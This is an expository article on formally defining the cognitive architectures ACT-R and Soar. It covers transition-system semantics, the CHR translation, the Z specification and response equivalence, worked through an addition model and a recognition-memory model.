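# Formal foundations for cognitive architectures and analysable agent behaviour

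## What a cognitive architecture is and why people formalise it

A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery that runs an artificial agent or a computer simulation of human thinking. It consists of the memories, the format in which they store information, and the control cycle that determines what happens next. In *Cognitive architectures*, Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) count as architecture whatever stays constant over time and across tasks. This excludes the knowledge and beliefs in the memories, because they change. They compare an architecture to a computer, which can run many programs, and to a building, whose foundations and roof stay put while people move the furniture.

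The two oldest architectures in wide use are ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational), whose development goes back to the late 1970s, and Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. Psychologists use ACT-R mainly to simulate people, including how long they take and which mistakes they make. Soar's developers have mostly wanted to build capable agents, and have used it for robots, game characters and simulated fighter pilots. Both architectures were developed as software and explained in prose. Formalising an architecture means defining it mathematically, precisely enough to prove statements about whatever runs on it.

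### One small task

Suppose a psychologist thinks that young children add 3 and 2 by counting on from 3, saying "four, five" and keeping track of how many steps they have taken. To test the idea, the psychologist writes a cognitive model, which is the set of rules and knowledge for this one task. The architecture supplies the memories, rule matching and timing. For a different task, such as reading road signs, the psychologist would write a different cognitive model but keep the same architecture.

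ACT-R stores facts as chunks, small records made of named slots and values. Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, illustrate this with counting facts: one chunk might have 3 in its *number* slot and 4 in its *successor* slot. They give a single rule that counts upwards. Addition needs a little more. Let a goal chunk have the slots *total* (3 at the start), *counted* (0) and *target* (2). Three production rules, if-then rules that test the agent's current state and change it or request something from a module, then do the work:

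- **Raise the total.** If *counted* differs from *target*, and the fact just recalled is about the number in *total*, write that number's successor into *total* and request the fact about the number in *counted*.
- **Raise the count.** If *counted* differs from *target*, and the fact just recalled is about the number in *counted*, write that number's successor into *counted* and request the fact about the number in *total*.
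- **Answer.** If *counted* equals *target*, report *total*.

Once the fact about 3 has been recalled, the total goes to 4, then the count to 1, then the total to 5, then the count to 2. The third rule then outputs 5.

### How ACT-R and Soar choose what to do

The odd alternation between total and count comes from the architecture. ACT-R consists of modules for goals, factual memory, vision, hand movements and so on, and each module exchanges information with the production rules through buffers. A buffer holds at most one chunk, and the rules can read only what is in the buffers, so the cognitive model cannot look up the successors of the total and the count at the same time.

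On each cycle ACT-R compares every production rule with the buffers. If several match, it chooses exactly one to fire by its utility, a learned number, usually with some random noise added. According to Gall and Frühwirth, firing usually takes 50 milliseconds, during which no other rule can match. The rule may overwrite slots, clear a buffer or send a request to a module, and the modules carry out requests in parallel while further rules fire. How long a recall takes depends on the chunk's activation, a number that rises with recent and frequent use. Utility and activation belong to what ACT-R researchers call the subsymbolic layer. For 3 + 2 the five firings take 250 milliseconds, plus the time for recall, and the psychologist can compare this total with the times of real children.

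In Soar, rules supply knowledge for choosing between operators, which are candidate actions in the mind or in the world, rather than competing as actions themselves. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the cycle in phases. New perceptions and recalled facts enter working memory. Then all matching rules fire in parallel, in waves, until nothing more changes. Some add descriptions of the situation, some propose operators, and some state preferences among the proposals. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. The rules for applying that operator then fire, again in parallel, and finally Soar sends out any commands they have produced.

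Laird's example is a program that builds a tower of blocks. If three blocks sit on top of others and are free to move, one proposal rule fires three times and creates three operators, and another rule can reject any operator that would move a block already in the tower. Sometimes the rules propose nothing, or their preferences do not settle the matter, or the selected operator stays selected because no rule can finish it. Soar then registers an impasse and opens a substate, in which the same cycle runs on the problem of what to do about the impasse. (Writers on Soar also use the word "chunk" for a rule that Soar has learned from such a substate, which has nothing to do with chunks in ACT-R.)

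A third family, BDI (beliefs, desires, intentions) agents, comes from agent programming. The programmer writes down the agent's current beliefs, its goals, and a library of plans, each with a condition for its use. A fixed interpreter repeatedly updates the beliefs from perception, picks a plan that suits a goal, adopts it as an intention and carries out a step of it. For example, a delivery robot that has to reach an upstairs room and believes the lift is broken would adopt the plan that uses the ramp.

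### States, steps and runs

The addition rules contain a mistake, which shows up when one lists every cognitive state the model can reach for the sum 0 + 1. A cognitive state is everything the formal account records about the agent at one moment. Assuming every recall succeeds at once, four states are enough for this sum.

| State | *total* | *counted* | Fact recalled | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
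| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 follows 0 | raise the total (to Halfway), or raise the count (to Wrong end) |
| Halfway | 1 | 0 | 1 follows 0 | raise the count (to Right end) |
| Right end | 1 | 1 | 2 follows 1 | answer 1 |
| Wrong end | 0 | 1 | 1 follows 0 | answer 0 |

The table describes a transition system, which is a set of states and the steps allowed between them. A run is one path through the system, and this system has two runs. At the start both slots contain 0, so the recalled fact applies to both and two rules match. If the first rule is selected, the cognitive model's final answer is 1. If the second is selected, the count reaches its target before the total changes, and the answer is 0.

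Nondeterminism means leaving open which of several allowed steps happens. It differs from probability because the table shows only that both runs can occur, not how often each does. Whether ACT-R itself allows more than one step here depends on its settings. Ragni, Sauerwald and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Formal Foundation of Cognitive Architectures*, point out that with noise in the utilities, several steps may lead out of a state, while without noise, only the step of the rule with the highest utility does. An analysis that covers both branches holds under either setting.

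A tester who tries all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 will get the right answer every time. Even a tester who thinks to try 0 + 1 may miss the fault, because if the utilities give the right rule a 95% chance of being selected, twenty trials in a row will all succeed a little over a third of the time. Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues (2018) point out in *But does it really do that?* that running an ACT-R model repeatedly is not guaranteed to reveal a defect. A search through the four states finds the fault here immediately.

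Unlike a search of single sums, a proof can cover infinitely many. At the start, *total* exceeds *counted* by the first number of the sum. Raising the total widens that gap by one, and raising the count narrows it by one again. So if the first number is at least 1, the two slots never hold the same value, the recalled fact never fits both rules, and every run ends in the right answer. This proof assumes perfect recall. If memory can return the wrong fact or none, more runs are possible, and covering them requires a new proof.

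### When the program is the only exact definition

The error in the toy case is easy to explain because the rules, the architecture and the idea of counting on all fit on a page. In real cases the cause is harder to find. If a psychologist's simulation gives 0 as the answer to 0 + 1, the theory may imply that children make this error, the architecture's software may settle ties in some peculiar way, or the cognitive model may lack a condition. To tell which, the psychologist needs to know exactly what the architecture does, independently of how the software behaves.

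Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2021), in *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R*, note that the standard account of ACT-R, a 2007 book by the psychologist John Anderson, describes the architecture only informally, and that the ACT-R software determines many of the details. The software therefore defines the theory's precise meaning, and nobody can show that it implements the theory correctly because there is no equally precise description to check it against. Soar has had the same problem. Lane and Gobet, in *A Methodology for Developing Computational Implementations of Scientific Theories*, complain that "the implementation is the theory", that Soar runs to around 50,000 lines, and that a cognitive model that works in one version may not work in the next.

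Lane and Gobet propose testing rather than mathematics as the remedy. They want every architecture to come with a suite of tests covering implementation details, the processes the theory names and the experimental results it explains. A rewritten program counts as the same theory if it passes the tests for processes and results. This surely takes less work than a formal definition, and it catches updates that would otherwise break an old result unnoticed. But the suite specifies only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so two programs could pass all of it and still give different answers to 0 + 1.

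In psychology, researchers test a theory by writing a cognitive model, running it many times and comparing its average error rates or response times with people's. Langenfeld and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that this comparison bears on the theory only if the model implements it correctly. A fault in the model may make its results differ from the human data even though the theory is true, and researchers then reject the theory. A fault may also happen to make the results match when the theory is false.

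False acceptance is probably the worse of the two, since few people look for a bug in a model that fits the data. Suppose children do get sums with zero wrong more often because of how they understand zero. The rules above would reproduce the pattern because they are missing a condition, and researchers would credit the counting-on theory with an explanation it does not contain.

Langenfeld and colleagues illustrate false rejection with an example from spatial reasoning. Participants read that *a* is to the left of *b* and *c* is to the right of *b*, and judge whether "*a* is to the left of *c*" contradicts this. In the ACT-R model of this task, two of the rules that place the third object are almost identical. One mistyped variable would leave the model with no rule able to fire on a problem that people solve easily.

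### Four aims

People who formalise architectures want different things from the exercise, and an account that serves one purpose well can be awkward for another.

The oldest reason to formalise a cognitive architecture is to define it unambiguously. In January 1990 a group at Carnegie Mellon University began to rewrite Soar and found that they didn't understand it well enough. Milnes, Pelton and colleagues (1992), in *A Specification of the Soar Cognitive Architecture in Z*, report that the published papers and the manual were out of date, too abstract and inconsistent with the program. They specified the whole architecture in Z, a language based on set theory, and hoped that future changes would be made in the specification first. The work clarified many details even for Soar's founders. But the specification was longer and closer to the code than they had wanted, and its errors were slow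 to find because they could not execute it. Cooper, Fox and colleagues, in *A systematic methodology for cognitive modelling*, avoided this last problem by using Sceptic, an executable specification language. They used their version of Soar to try out three changes to its working memory.

A second reason to formalise architectures is to compare them. Laird (2021), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, finds the two very similar in outline but sees no straightforward way to convert programs from one to the other. A main reason is that ACT-R confines working memory to a fixed set of buffers, while Soar's can grow without limit. Ragni and colleagues worry that cognitive models on different architectures may fit the same data by different strategies, and that nobody can see this while each model is written in its own architecture's terms. They defined a general framework that can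 represent both architectures, then translated an ACT-R and a Soar version of one theory of recognition memory into it. Recognition memory here is the ability to tell whether a word was on a list learned earlier. The two implementations look very different, but the translation shows that they give the same responses to the same inputs.

Others formalise models to find defects. In the spatial reasoning task, the premises can combine in sixteen ways. Langenfeld and colleagues used an automatic solver to check every way the rules could build the mental arrangement for each combination. Within a fraction of a second, it found a combination for which the arrangement was wrong. A rule put the wrong variable into a slot, probably because of a copy-and-paste error, and the cognitive model's programmers had not noticed.

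The last aim, assurance that an agent meets its requirements, matters most where cognitive models are used to perform tasks rather than to explain a mind. In *Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models*, Mili, MacKlem and colleagues mention automatic piloting and military simulation, and observe that developers validated such systems only by extensive testing because they had no formal definition of correctness. Their running example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They write requirements as patterns, which must occur, and conflicts, which must not. For example, whenever the agent removes a disk from a peg, it must eventually place that disk on a peg, and it must do nothing else in between. They keep such requirements separate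 from the demand that the agent behave like a person, which is harder to state and which developers can leave to testing. A proof covers only the listed requirements, so an agent could satisfy the two above and still put a larger disk on a smaller one unless a conflict forbids it.

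## Writing an architecture down as a transition system

The search and the proof for the addition rules both depended on an exact account of the steps the agent can take. An operational semantics provides this by defining mathematically which step each rule may cause in each state. Two groups independently developed one for ACT-R. Rebecca Albrecht and Bernd Westphal published F-ACT-R in 2014. Gall and Frühwirth, at Ulm University, formalised the core of the production rule system in *A Formal Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, and later rebuilt their account on top of F-ACT-R.

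### From rules to states

F-ACT-R starts from what a modeller can write down. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski restate its definitions in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*. Each module has a signature made of three finite sets: its buffers, its queries and its action symbols. A query is a yes-or-no question about the module, such as whether it is busy. The memory module, for instance, has a retrieval buffer and an action symbol for requesting a fact. A production rule pairs a precondition with an action. The precondition is a statement about buffer slots and queries, and the action lists what to do to which buffer, with which slot values. A cognitive model is a finite set of such rules together with a finite set of chunks.

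The architecture gives these symbols meaning through an interpretation function, which defines what each action symbol does, and a selection mechanism, which picks the rule to fire.

The cognitive state is a function γ (gamma) that assigns a pair (*c*, *d*) to every buffer, where *c* is a chunk and *d* is a delay. If *d* is 0, the chunk is in the buffer and rules can read it. If *d* is 50, the chunk will arrive in 50 milliseconds. The state therefore includes a pending request and its result, because γ already records which fact memory will deliver, even though no rule can use it yet.

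The architecture allows a step from γ to γ′, labelled with a rule *r* and a duration *t*, under three conditions. The state γ must satisfy the precondition of *r*. The selection mechanism must choose *r*, which takes time *t*. Finally, γ′ must be the result of applying the interpretation of every action in *r* to γ. The transition system consists of all the states and all such steps.

### The addition task, state by state

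The ACT-R tutorial has its own version of addition by counting on, with four rules. Three do much the same work as the rules described earlier (the tutorial calls the two slots *sum* and *count* instead of *total* and *counted*). The fourth, *initialize-addition*, fires only while *total* is empty. It copies the first number into *total*, sets *counted* to 0 and requests the fact about the number in *total*. Here is the run for 3 + 2 if every firing and every recall takes 50 milliseconds:

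| Time (ms) | *total* | *counted* | Retrieval buffer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | empty | empty | initialise |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 4 follows 3, delay 50 | wait |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 4 follows 3, delay 0 | raise the total |
| 150 | 4 | 0 | 1 follows 0, delay 50 | wait |
| 200 | 4 | 0 | 1 follows 0, delay 0 | raise the count |
| 250 | 4 | 1 | 5 follows 4, delay 50 | wait |
| 300 | 4 | 1 | 5 follows 4, delay 0 | raise the total |
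| 350 | 5 | 1 | 2 follows 1, delay 50 | wait |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 2 follows 1, delay 0 | raise the count |
| 450 | 5 | 2 | 6 follows 5, delay 50 | answer |

The answer comes at 500 milliseconds, after six firings and four waits. The answer rule needs nothing from memory, so it can fire while the last recall is still under way.

The waits do not fit the definition above, in which every step carries a rule. At 50 milliseconds no precondition holds, because the only useful fact has not arrived. Gall and Frühwirth point out that F-ACT-R has no step for this situation, so under a literal reading the run gets stuck in the second row. They found other gaps too. F-ACT-R leaves the matching of variables implicit in the selection mechanism. It computes the effects of an action from the history of buffer contents, although a rule's utility also depends on when earlier rules fired. Its definition of a step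 also refers to a set of chunks that the 2014 paper never defines.

The formalisation must also specify whether a chunk keeps its identity when its slots change. In the first step of an addition run printed by Langenfeld and colleagues, the goal buffer holds a chunk called *c*₀ both before and after *initialize-addition* fills two of its slots. Gall and Frühwirth avoid this ambiguity by making chunks immutable, so overwriting a slot puts a new chunk with a new identifier into the buffer.

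### A general definition and two ways of filling it in

Gall and Frühwirth call their most general definition the very abstract semantics. A state is now a tuple ⟨Δ; γ; υ; *t*⟩. Δ is the store of all chunks, γ is the cognitive state as before, and *t* is the time. υ is a collection of logical facts that holds everything else, such as the contents of long-term memory and the numbers of the subsymbolic layer.

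To define a rule step, they use a selection function that maps the state to a set of candidates. Each candidate is a rule together with values for its variables. An interpretation function then maps the chosen candidate to a set of possible effects, each made up of new chunks Δ\*, new buffer contents γ\* and new facts υ\*. Any candidate combined with any of its effects gives a permitted step

⟨Δ; γ; υ; *t*⟩ → ⟨Δ ∘ Δ\*; γ′; υ ∧ υ\*; *t* + δ⟩

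where δ is the firing time and ∘ merges the two chunk stores. For each buffer the rule acted on, γ′ takes its contents from γ\*. Every other buffer keeps its chunk, and its delay shrinks by δ, though never below 0.

The other kind of step applies no rule. In typical versions of ACT-R, it occurs when no rule matches but a request is pending. Time then advances by the shortest remaining delay, and the chunk whose delay has ended becomes readable. The four waits in the addition run are steps of this kind.

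This definition allows nondeterminism in two places, the choice of rule and the answer to a request, and doesn't specify how either is determined. It therefore fits many variants of ACT-R, but Gall and Frühwirth concede that it can be too abstract for useful reasoning about a particular cognitive model.

They fill in the open parts in two ways. In the abstract semantics, every matching rule may fire, a request may return any suitable chunk, and there is no clock. The refined semantics follows the reference manual of the standard ACT-R software and allows each action at most one possible effect. They proved that every run of the refined semantics is also a run of the abstract semantics. So if no abstract run of the addition rules ends with a wrong sum, no refined run does either. The converse fails because the refined semantics can rule out an abstract run.

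### Translation into an executable language

Gall and Frühwirth make the abstract semantics executable by translating it into Constraint Handling Rules (CHR), a programming language whose programs work on a collection of logical statements called constraints. A typical CHR rule has a head, a guard and a body. If the collection contains the constraints in the head and the guard is true, the program replaces those constraints with the ones in the body.

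An ACT-R state becomes one *delta* constraint, which lists all the chunks, and one *gamma* constraint per buffer, which gives the buffer's chunk and delay. Translated in this way, the rule for raising the total would remove the *delta* constraint and the *gamma* constraints. Its guard would check that the goal chunk and the recalled fact both have delay 0, and that the fact is about the number in *total*. Its body would compute the new chunks and put updated constraints back. For steps without a rule, a single line serves every cognitive model:

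*gamma*(*B*, *C*, *D*) ⇔ *D* > 0 | *gamma*(*B*, *C*, 0)

In words, if the chunk *C* in buffer *B* has a delay above 0, the program may set the delay to 0.

Gall and Frühwirth prove that this translation is sound and complete. If chr(σ) is the translation of a state σ, then the cognitive model has a step from σ to σ′ exactly when the translated program has a step from chr(σ) to chr(σ′). Soundness means that every step in the ACT-R model has a corresponding step in the CHR program, and completeness means that every step in the program from chr(σ) to chr(σ′) has a corresponding step in the model.

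An analysis of the CHR program could be wrong about the cognitive model if the translation lost or added steps. For the sum 0 + 1, two rules match, and one of them leads to the wrong answer. If the translation lost the step made by that rule, the analysis would miss this error. If the translation added steps, the program might skip a count in 3 + 2, and the analysis would report an error that the cognitive model does not have.

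The proof first puts the rules into a normal form, in which each buffer test mentions every slot exactly once. It then shows by induction on the number of actions in a rule that the CHR body computes the same effects as the interpretation function. The proof relies on built-in operations for carrying out actions and merging chunk stores, which the paper specifies by their results. Anyone who implements these operations still has to show that the code meets the specification.

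The theorem also covers only the syntax that the paper defines, in which a slot test can only check for equality. The addition rules need to test that *counted* differs from *target*. Without that condition, the addition run could wrongly continue past its last state. The fact about 5 could arrive, *raise the total* would match, and the total would go to 6. A CHR guard can test for inequality, so the condition is easy to add, but the published proof doesn't cover it.

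The translation lets modellers use existing CHR analyses, including a test of whether the order in which rules fire can affect the result.

### Four choices and what they cost

Gall and Frühwirth separate the cognitive model from the architecture by listing what belongs to each. The cognitive model supplies the chunk types and their slots, the production rules and the start state. The architecture supplies the rest, including the buffers, the available actions, the firing time, the selection of rules and the way modules answer requests. When the division is clear, researchers need to formalise the architecture only once. Langenfeld and colleagues do this with timed automata (state machines with clocks), using one set of automata for every cognitive model that uses the same modules.

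Numerical settings are harder to assign to either the architecture or the model. Under Gall and Frühwirth's division, changing the firing time produces a different architecture, and a proof that used the old value no longer applies. By contrast, Langenfeld and colleagues in 2018 counted a badly chosen setting, such as the memory decay rate, as a defect in the cognitive model. It is probably best to treat the settings as a third ingredient and state them with every result, because the same rules can pass or fail depending on the settings.

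An analysis that replaces utility and activation with nondeterminism covers every value they could take, with any amount of noise, and keeps the states simple. If the formal account computes activation, it has to record when the agent used each chunk. Two moments with identical buffers are then usually different states, so an exhaustive search has far more states to cover.

A nondeterministic account loses all information about frequency, and some of the errors the analysis finds in it may be impossible. Langenfeld and colleagues assume perfect memory in their timed automata, meaning that any chunk that fits a request can be retrieved. They argue that errors found on this assumption remain when activation is added, so modellers should remove them first. This seems right for addition, where exactly one fact fits each request. It is less convincing when several chunks fit, because the error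 may require retrieving a chunk that is always less active than another. Assuming perfect memory also hides errors, since a cognitive model with no rule for a failed recall can pass the analysis and then get stuck when the agent forgets something. Nondeterminism covers forgetting only if the formal account includes failure among the possible results of a request.

In the abstract semantics, firing a rule takes no time, and a chunk is either ready or pending. A pending chunk may become ready at any moment, even while some rule could fire. Suppose an agent requests a fact that takes 300 milliseconds to recall and at the same moment starts looking for an object, which takes 100. The untimed analysis includes runs in which the fact arrives first. A proof that covers those runs holds for any durations, which is useful when the exact durations are unknown. But an error that occurs only in those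 runs is a false alarm, and an untimed analysis cannot show whether the agent could respond as fast as people do.

A cruder way to drop time is to write the result of each request directly into the next state, as if modules responded instantly. Langenfeld and colleagues did this in their 2018 analysis of the spatial reasoning task. They could do so because every step of that cognitive model waits until memory and the module that holds the mental arrangement have finished. The shortcut could miss runs of a cognitive model whose rules fire while requests are pending.

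F-ACT-R and its successors treat the architecture as a single block. Langenfeld and colleagues argued in 2021 that this makes proofs difficult, because proving an implementation correct requires reasoning about the modules' interactions and their internal behaviour at the same time. In their alternative, P-ACT-R, each module and each rule is a separate process with a list of the signals it sends and receives and the variables it shares. A scheduling process waits 50 milliseconds, signals all rules to test their preconditions, and then signals one of the rules that passed. That rule sends each module one action, which may be an explicit instruction to do nothing. A module that needs time signals the scheduler when it has finished.

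P-ACT-R grew out of a project to make the architecture modular. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2020), in *A framework for the formal operational description of ACT-R*, defined interfaces and invariants for timed automata, so that any module that conforms to them can be used to run a cognitive model. An invariant is a statement that holds in every reachable state. A researcher with a new theory of memory could then replace one module without rewriting the rest. Langenfeld and colleagues also supplied one full set of modules, based on the textual description of ACT-R.

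Separate modules add intermediate states, most of which do not correspond to any cognitive state. P-ACT-R also leaves open how a module computes its result and how a rule tests its precondition. It can therefore show which components signal which others and when, but it cannot show whether the addition rules return 5 unless someone specifies those computations.

### Soar in Z

Milnes and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon group that specified Soar, kept far more detail than any of these accounts of ACT-R. They used Z, a notation that describes a system by its possible states and by operations that relate the state before to the state after. Their specification covers Soar's memories, rule matching, learning, input and output, and the decision procedure that interprets preferences and registers impasses. A single top-level operation moves the whole architecture forward by one step. They placed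 the user interface outside the architecture. They treated numbers and an algorithm for ordering a rule's conditions as matters of implementation and put them in appendices.

The group had some evidence that formalising would help. Somebody had already described one small module, which interprets preferences, in first-order logic for an earlier version of Soar. When the group updated that description, they could quickly answer precise questions about the module's behaviour, which encouraged them to specify everything.

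Control was the hard part to specify, because much of Soar's design lies in the order in which things happen and Z offers little for describing order. The group first described the sequences and loops in prose, which was too imprecise. They then tried to define the set of all permitted sequences of states, but the definitions became cumbersome because several components have their own internal control. Finally, they drew a state machine for each component and wrote a Z operation for every transition. The specification therefore became a transition system, although Z was designed for something else.

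Writing the specification also showed that Soar had no description at any level between general prose and program code. This is one reason the specification is so close to the code. The group found it hard to write an abstract specification that could still guide programmers, and left that task to later researchers. Their specification works well as a reference for programmers, but a proof about a particular Soar agent would have to deal with much machinery irrelevant to the property being proved.

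### Does the formal account match the software?

A result about the formal account carries over to the working program only if the two agree. For ACT-R, Gall and Frühwirth accept that they cannot prove this because they had to work from informal descriptions. Even collecting those descriptions takes work, since the official definition of ACT-R is spread over many articles and monographs, according to Whitehill's *Understanding ACT-R* (2013). In principle, one could verify the formal account against the program's source code, which is exact, but the proof would have to cover all the technical detail that the semantics was meant to leave out.

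Gall and Frühwirth offer indirect support. They followed the reference manual closely when they wrote the refined semantics, and they proved that the abstract semantics includes every run of the refined semantics. This gives some protection against misreadings of the manual, because a mistake in the refined semantics does not affect an abstract analysis as long as the software's real behaviour stays within the abstract runs. They also report that an older version of their CHR implementation matched the results of typical ACT-R implementations under several ways of choosing between rules, though this evidence has the usual limits of testing. *Translation of ACT-R Cognitive Models to CHR* mentions errors in the previous formulations as one reason why the previous translation no longer fitted the current semantics.

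Agreement between independent accounts is further evidence, though weaker than it looks. Gall and Frühwirth showed that their abstract semantics is an instance of a definition in the style of F-ACT-R, but they had improved that definition first. Two groups working from the same informal descriptions can also misread them in the same way. Langenfeld and colleagues outline a closer match between P-ACT-R and their timed automata, called a weak bisimulation, in which each system can match whatever the other does from corresponding states, ignoring internal steps. The outline assumes that the automata test preconditions and compute module results correctly, and it relates P-ACT-R to another formal account, not to the software.

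Disagreements between formal accounts expose questions that the informal descriptions left unclear. In Gall and Frühwirth's account, the architecture matches a rule and then spends 50 milliseconds firing it, and anything that arrives in the meantime does not affect that rule. In P-ACT-R, the 50 milliseconds come before the matching, and the wait starts again if a module finishes during it. Suppose the last recall in the addition run takes 30 milliseconds instead of 50. The answer then comes 50 milliseconds after the last count under the first account and 80 milliseconds after it under the second. With more rules, the two accounts could even lead to different rules firing, because P-ACT-R would include the newly arrived fact in the matching. The accounts cannot both be right about the same version of the software, and no proof within either one would show which is wrong.

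Human error in the formalisation is another risk. Langenfeld and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that their earlier analyses relied on translating both the cognitive model and the architecture by hand, and that a mistake in either translation could leave a defect undetected. A well-structured formalisation of the architecture lets researchers automate the translation of cognitive models. They still have to formalise the architecture by hand, but they can reuse the result, which gives them more chances to notice its faults.

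One can also build the software from the formal account. Milnes and colleagues included an appendix on programming techniques that keep an implementation very close to the specification. Gall and Frühwirth went further and translated their semantics directly into a CHR program. This approach is attractive for a new agent, but in psychology the published results came from the old software, so somebody would have to show that the new program reproduces them.

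When the analysis finds an error, the modeller can check it by trying to reproduce it in the ACT-R software, setting the utilities so that the same rules fire. If the program makes the same mistake, the error is real, even if the formal account is flawed. When the analysis finds no error, there is nothing to reproduce, so confidence in the cognitive model depends entirely on the formal account being correct.

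## Comparing architectures and showing that two models are equivalent

F-ACT-R and its successors describe only ACT-R, and the Z specification describes only Soar. They are little help to a psychologist who has an ACT-R program and a Soar program for the same task and wants to know whether the two express the same theory. The psychologist needs a mathematical framework that can represent both programs, and a definition of when two programs in that framework are equivalent.

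### One frame for ACT-R and Soar

Ragni and colleagues offer both under the name *general cognitive architecture*. It keeps the architecture apart from the cognitive model. The architecture is a frame, a tuple ⟨Σ, Γ, 𝒞, *M*, *E*, *F*⟩ with these parts:

- Σ is a set of symbols, and Γ contains those symbols that can arrive as input.
- 𝒞 is the set of possible chunks.
- *M* is a finite set of modules.
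- *E* contains the modules that interact with the environment.
- *F* is the information flow. It determines which modules may pass chunks to which others, and by which operations.

Each module is a pair (*g*, *O*), where *O* lists the module's operations, such as storing or retrieving a chunk. The guard function *g* takes a chunk, an operation and a record of earlier operations with their times, and returns 1 if the operation succeeds and 0 if it fails. For factual memory in ACT-R, the guard could calculate a chunk's activation from the record and return 1 if the activation is above a threshold. The frame thus represents the subsymbolic layer as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. Because the same chunk with the same record always gives the same outcome, the frame has no direct way to express a retrieval that succeeds 70% of the time.

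A state is a triple (*C*, *I*, ℓ). *C* is the finite set of chunks that currently exist, *I* gives the contents of each chunk, and ℓ gives the chunks in each module. At the start of the sum 3 + 2, *C* would include a goal chunk, *I* would give it the contents *total* 3, *counted* 0 and *target* 2, and ℓ would place it in the goal module. Because *I* is separate from *C*, a chunk can keep its identity while its contents change. A key may have several values, since Soar allows this.

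A transition is a tuple (*s*₁, *u*, Ω, *d*, *s*₂). Given the input *u*, the agent performs the operations in Ω, takes time *d* and moves from state *s*₁ to state *s*₂. Each operation specifies a chunk, its source module and its destination module. A transition is admissible if it respects the information flow and the guard functions, and a run is a sequence of admissible transitions.

A cognitive model is a tuple (*S*, *s*₀, Δ, *F*, α), where *S* is the set of states, *s*₀ the start state, Δ the transitions, *F* the final states and α the output function. This *F* is unrelated to the information flow, which is also written *F*. The output function takes a final state and the run that led to it, and returns a chunk as the answer.

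Embedding an architecture in the frame mostly means choosing *M*, *E* and *F*. ACT-R gets modules for declarative (factual) memory, the current goal, partial results, vision and hearing, and the last two make up *E*. Production rules need no module because they become transitions, and a transition exists only where the rule's condition holds. Soar gets three modules: working memory, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for past situations. Perceptions arrive in working memory, so *E* contains only working memory, and all information flow must start or end there. One transition in the Soar embedding runs from just before one input phase to just before the next and includes all the waves of parallel rule firing in between.

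Both embeddings are outlines: the ACT-R one omits partial matching and spreading activation, which also influence what memory returns, and the Soar one has no provision for impasses and substates. The treatment of buffers is probably the more serious gap, since Laird found buffers a main obstacle to converting programs between the two architectures. In the frame, ℓ can put any finite number of chunks in any module, and Ragni and colleagues suggest a separate module for the retrieval buffer only where one is needed. The transitions of each cognitive model would therefore have to enforce ACT-R's limit of one chunk per buffer, which forced the addition rules to alternate between total and count. This makes a fixed restriction of the architecture look like a peculiarity of individual programs.

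### Recognition memory in both architectures

Ragni and colleagues tried out the frame on recognition memory, where people judge whether a word is old (on a list they studied) or new. The two-high-threshold model is a psychological theory of their answers, with three probabilities. A person who sees an old word detects that it is old with probability *D*ₒ. A person who sees a new word detects that it is new with probability *D*ₙ. Anyone who detects nothing guesses, and says "old" with probability *g*. This gives

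P("old" | old word) = *D*ₒ + (1 − *D*ₒ)*g*

P("old" | new word) = (1 − *D*ₙ)*g*

The theory is awkward to program in ACT-R. The obvious version tries to retrieve the word from memory and guesses if this fails. But new words are never in memory, so this version always guesses at them, and nothing in it corresponds to *D*ₙ. Ragni and colleagues avoided this by switching off the learning of activations and setting the retrieval threshold so low that memory always finds an old word. In effect, the program then always has the right answer available. Competing production rules, with random noise in their utilities, determine whether it gives that answer or guesses.

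Over 10,000 runs, the detection rates were 47.02% for old words and 31.74% for new ones, close to the results Bröder and Schütz published in 2009. The match is weak evidence for the theory, because a programmer can set the utilities to produce almost any rates. Ragni and colleagues themselves find this use of utilities psychologically implausible.

Soar lets the programmer attach probabilities to competing operators, so the Soar version can follow the theory directly. It checks semantic memory to see whether the word is known. It then proposes one operator that gives the right answer, with probability *D*ₒ or *D*ₙ, and another that leads to a guess. If the guessing operator is selected, the model selects between two more operators with probabilities *g* and 1 − *g*.

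In the common frame, the ACT-R version has 16 states and 19 transitions, and the Soar version has 8 states and 10 transitions, if states that differ only in the word shown count as one. Ragni and colleagues call two cognitive models response equivalent if, for every input, they can reach final states with the same answers. (The published wording leaves open whether all possible answers must match or just one. Only the first reading makes sense, because under the second, *A* could be equivalent to *B* and *B* to *C* without *A* being equivalent to *C*.)

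Both versions can answer "old" or "new" to any word, whether or not it was on the list, so they are response equivalent. This is strictly true only once two details of the published embedding are corrected. The ACT-R version lists only the new words as possible inputs, while the Soar version lists all the words. The definition also compares the contents of the answer chunks literally, so both programs must write their answer under the same slot name.

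### How much response equivalence establishes

The definition depends only on which answers are possible, not on how often they occur. With *D*ₒ at 0.47, raising the guessing rate in one version from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance of saying "old" to an old word from 0.735 to 0.947. The set of possible answers stays the same, so the two versions remain equivalent. A program that ignores the word and tosses a coin to choose its answer also counts as equivalent.

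| Program | P("old") for an old word | P("old") for a new word |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted detection rates, *g* = 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.34 |
| Fitted detection rates, *g* = 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.61 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three programs in the table are response equivalent, although no psychologist would call them the same theory of recognition memory, since the coin tosser has no memory. Response equivalence is a useful test when each input has only one possible answer, as in addition by the corrected rules, but it barely distinguishes between models of recognition memory, because random guessing makes every answer possible.

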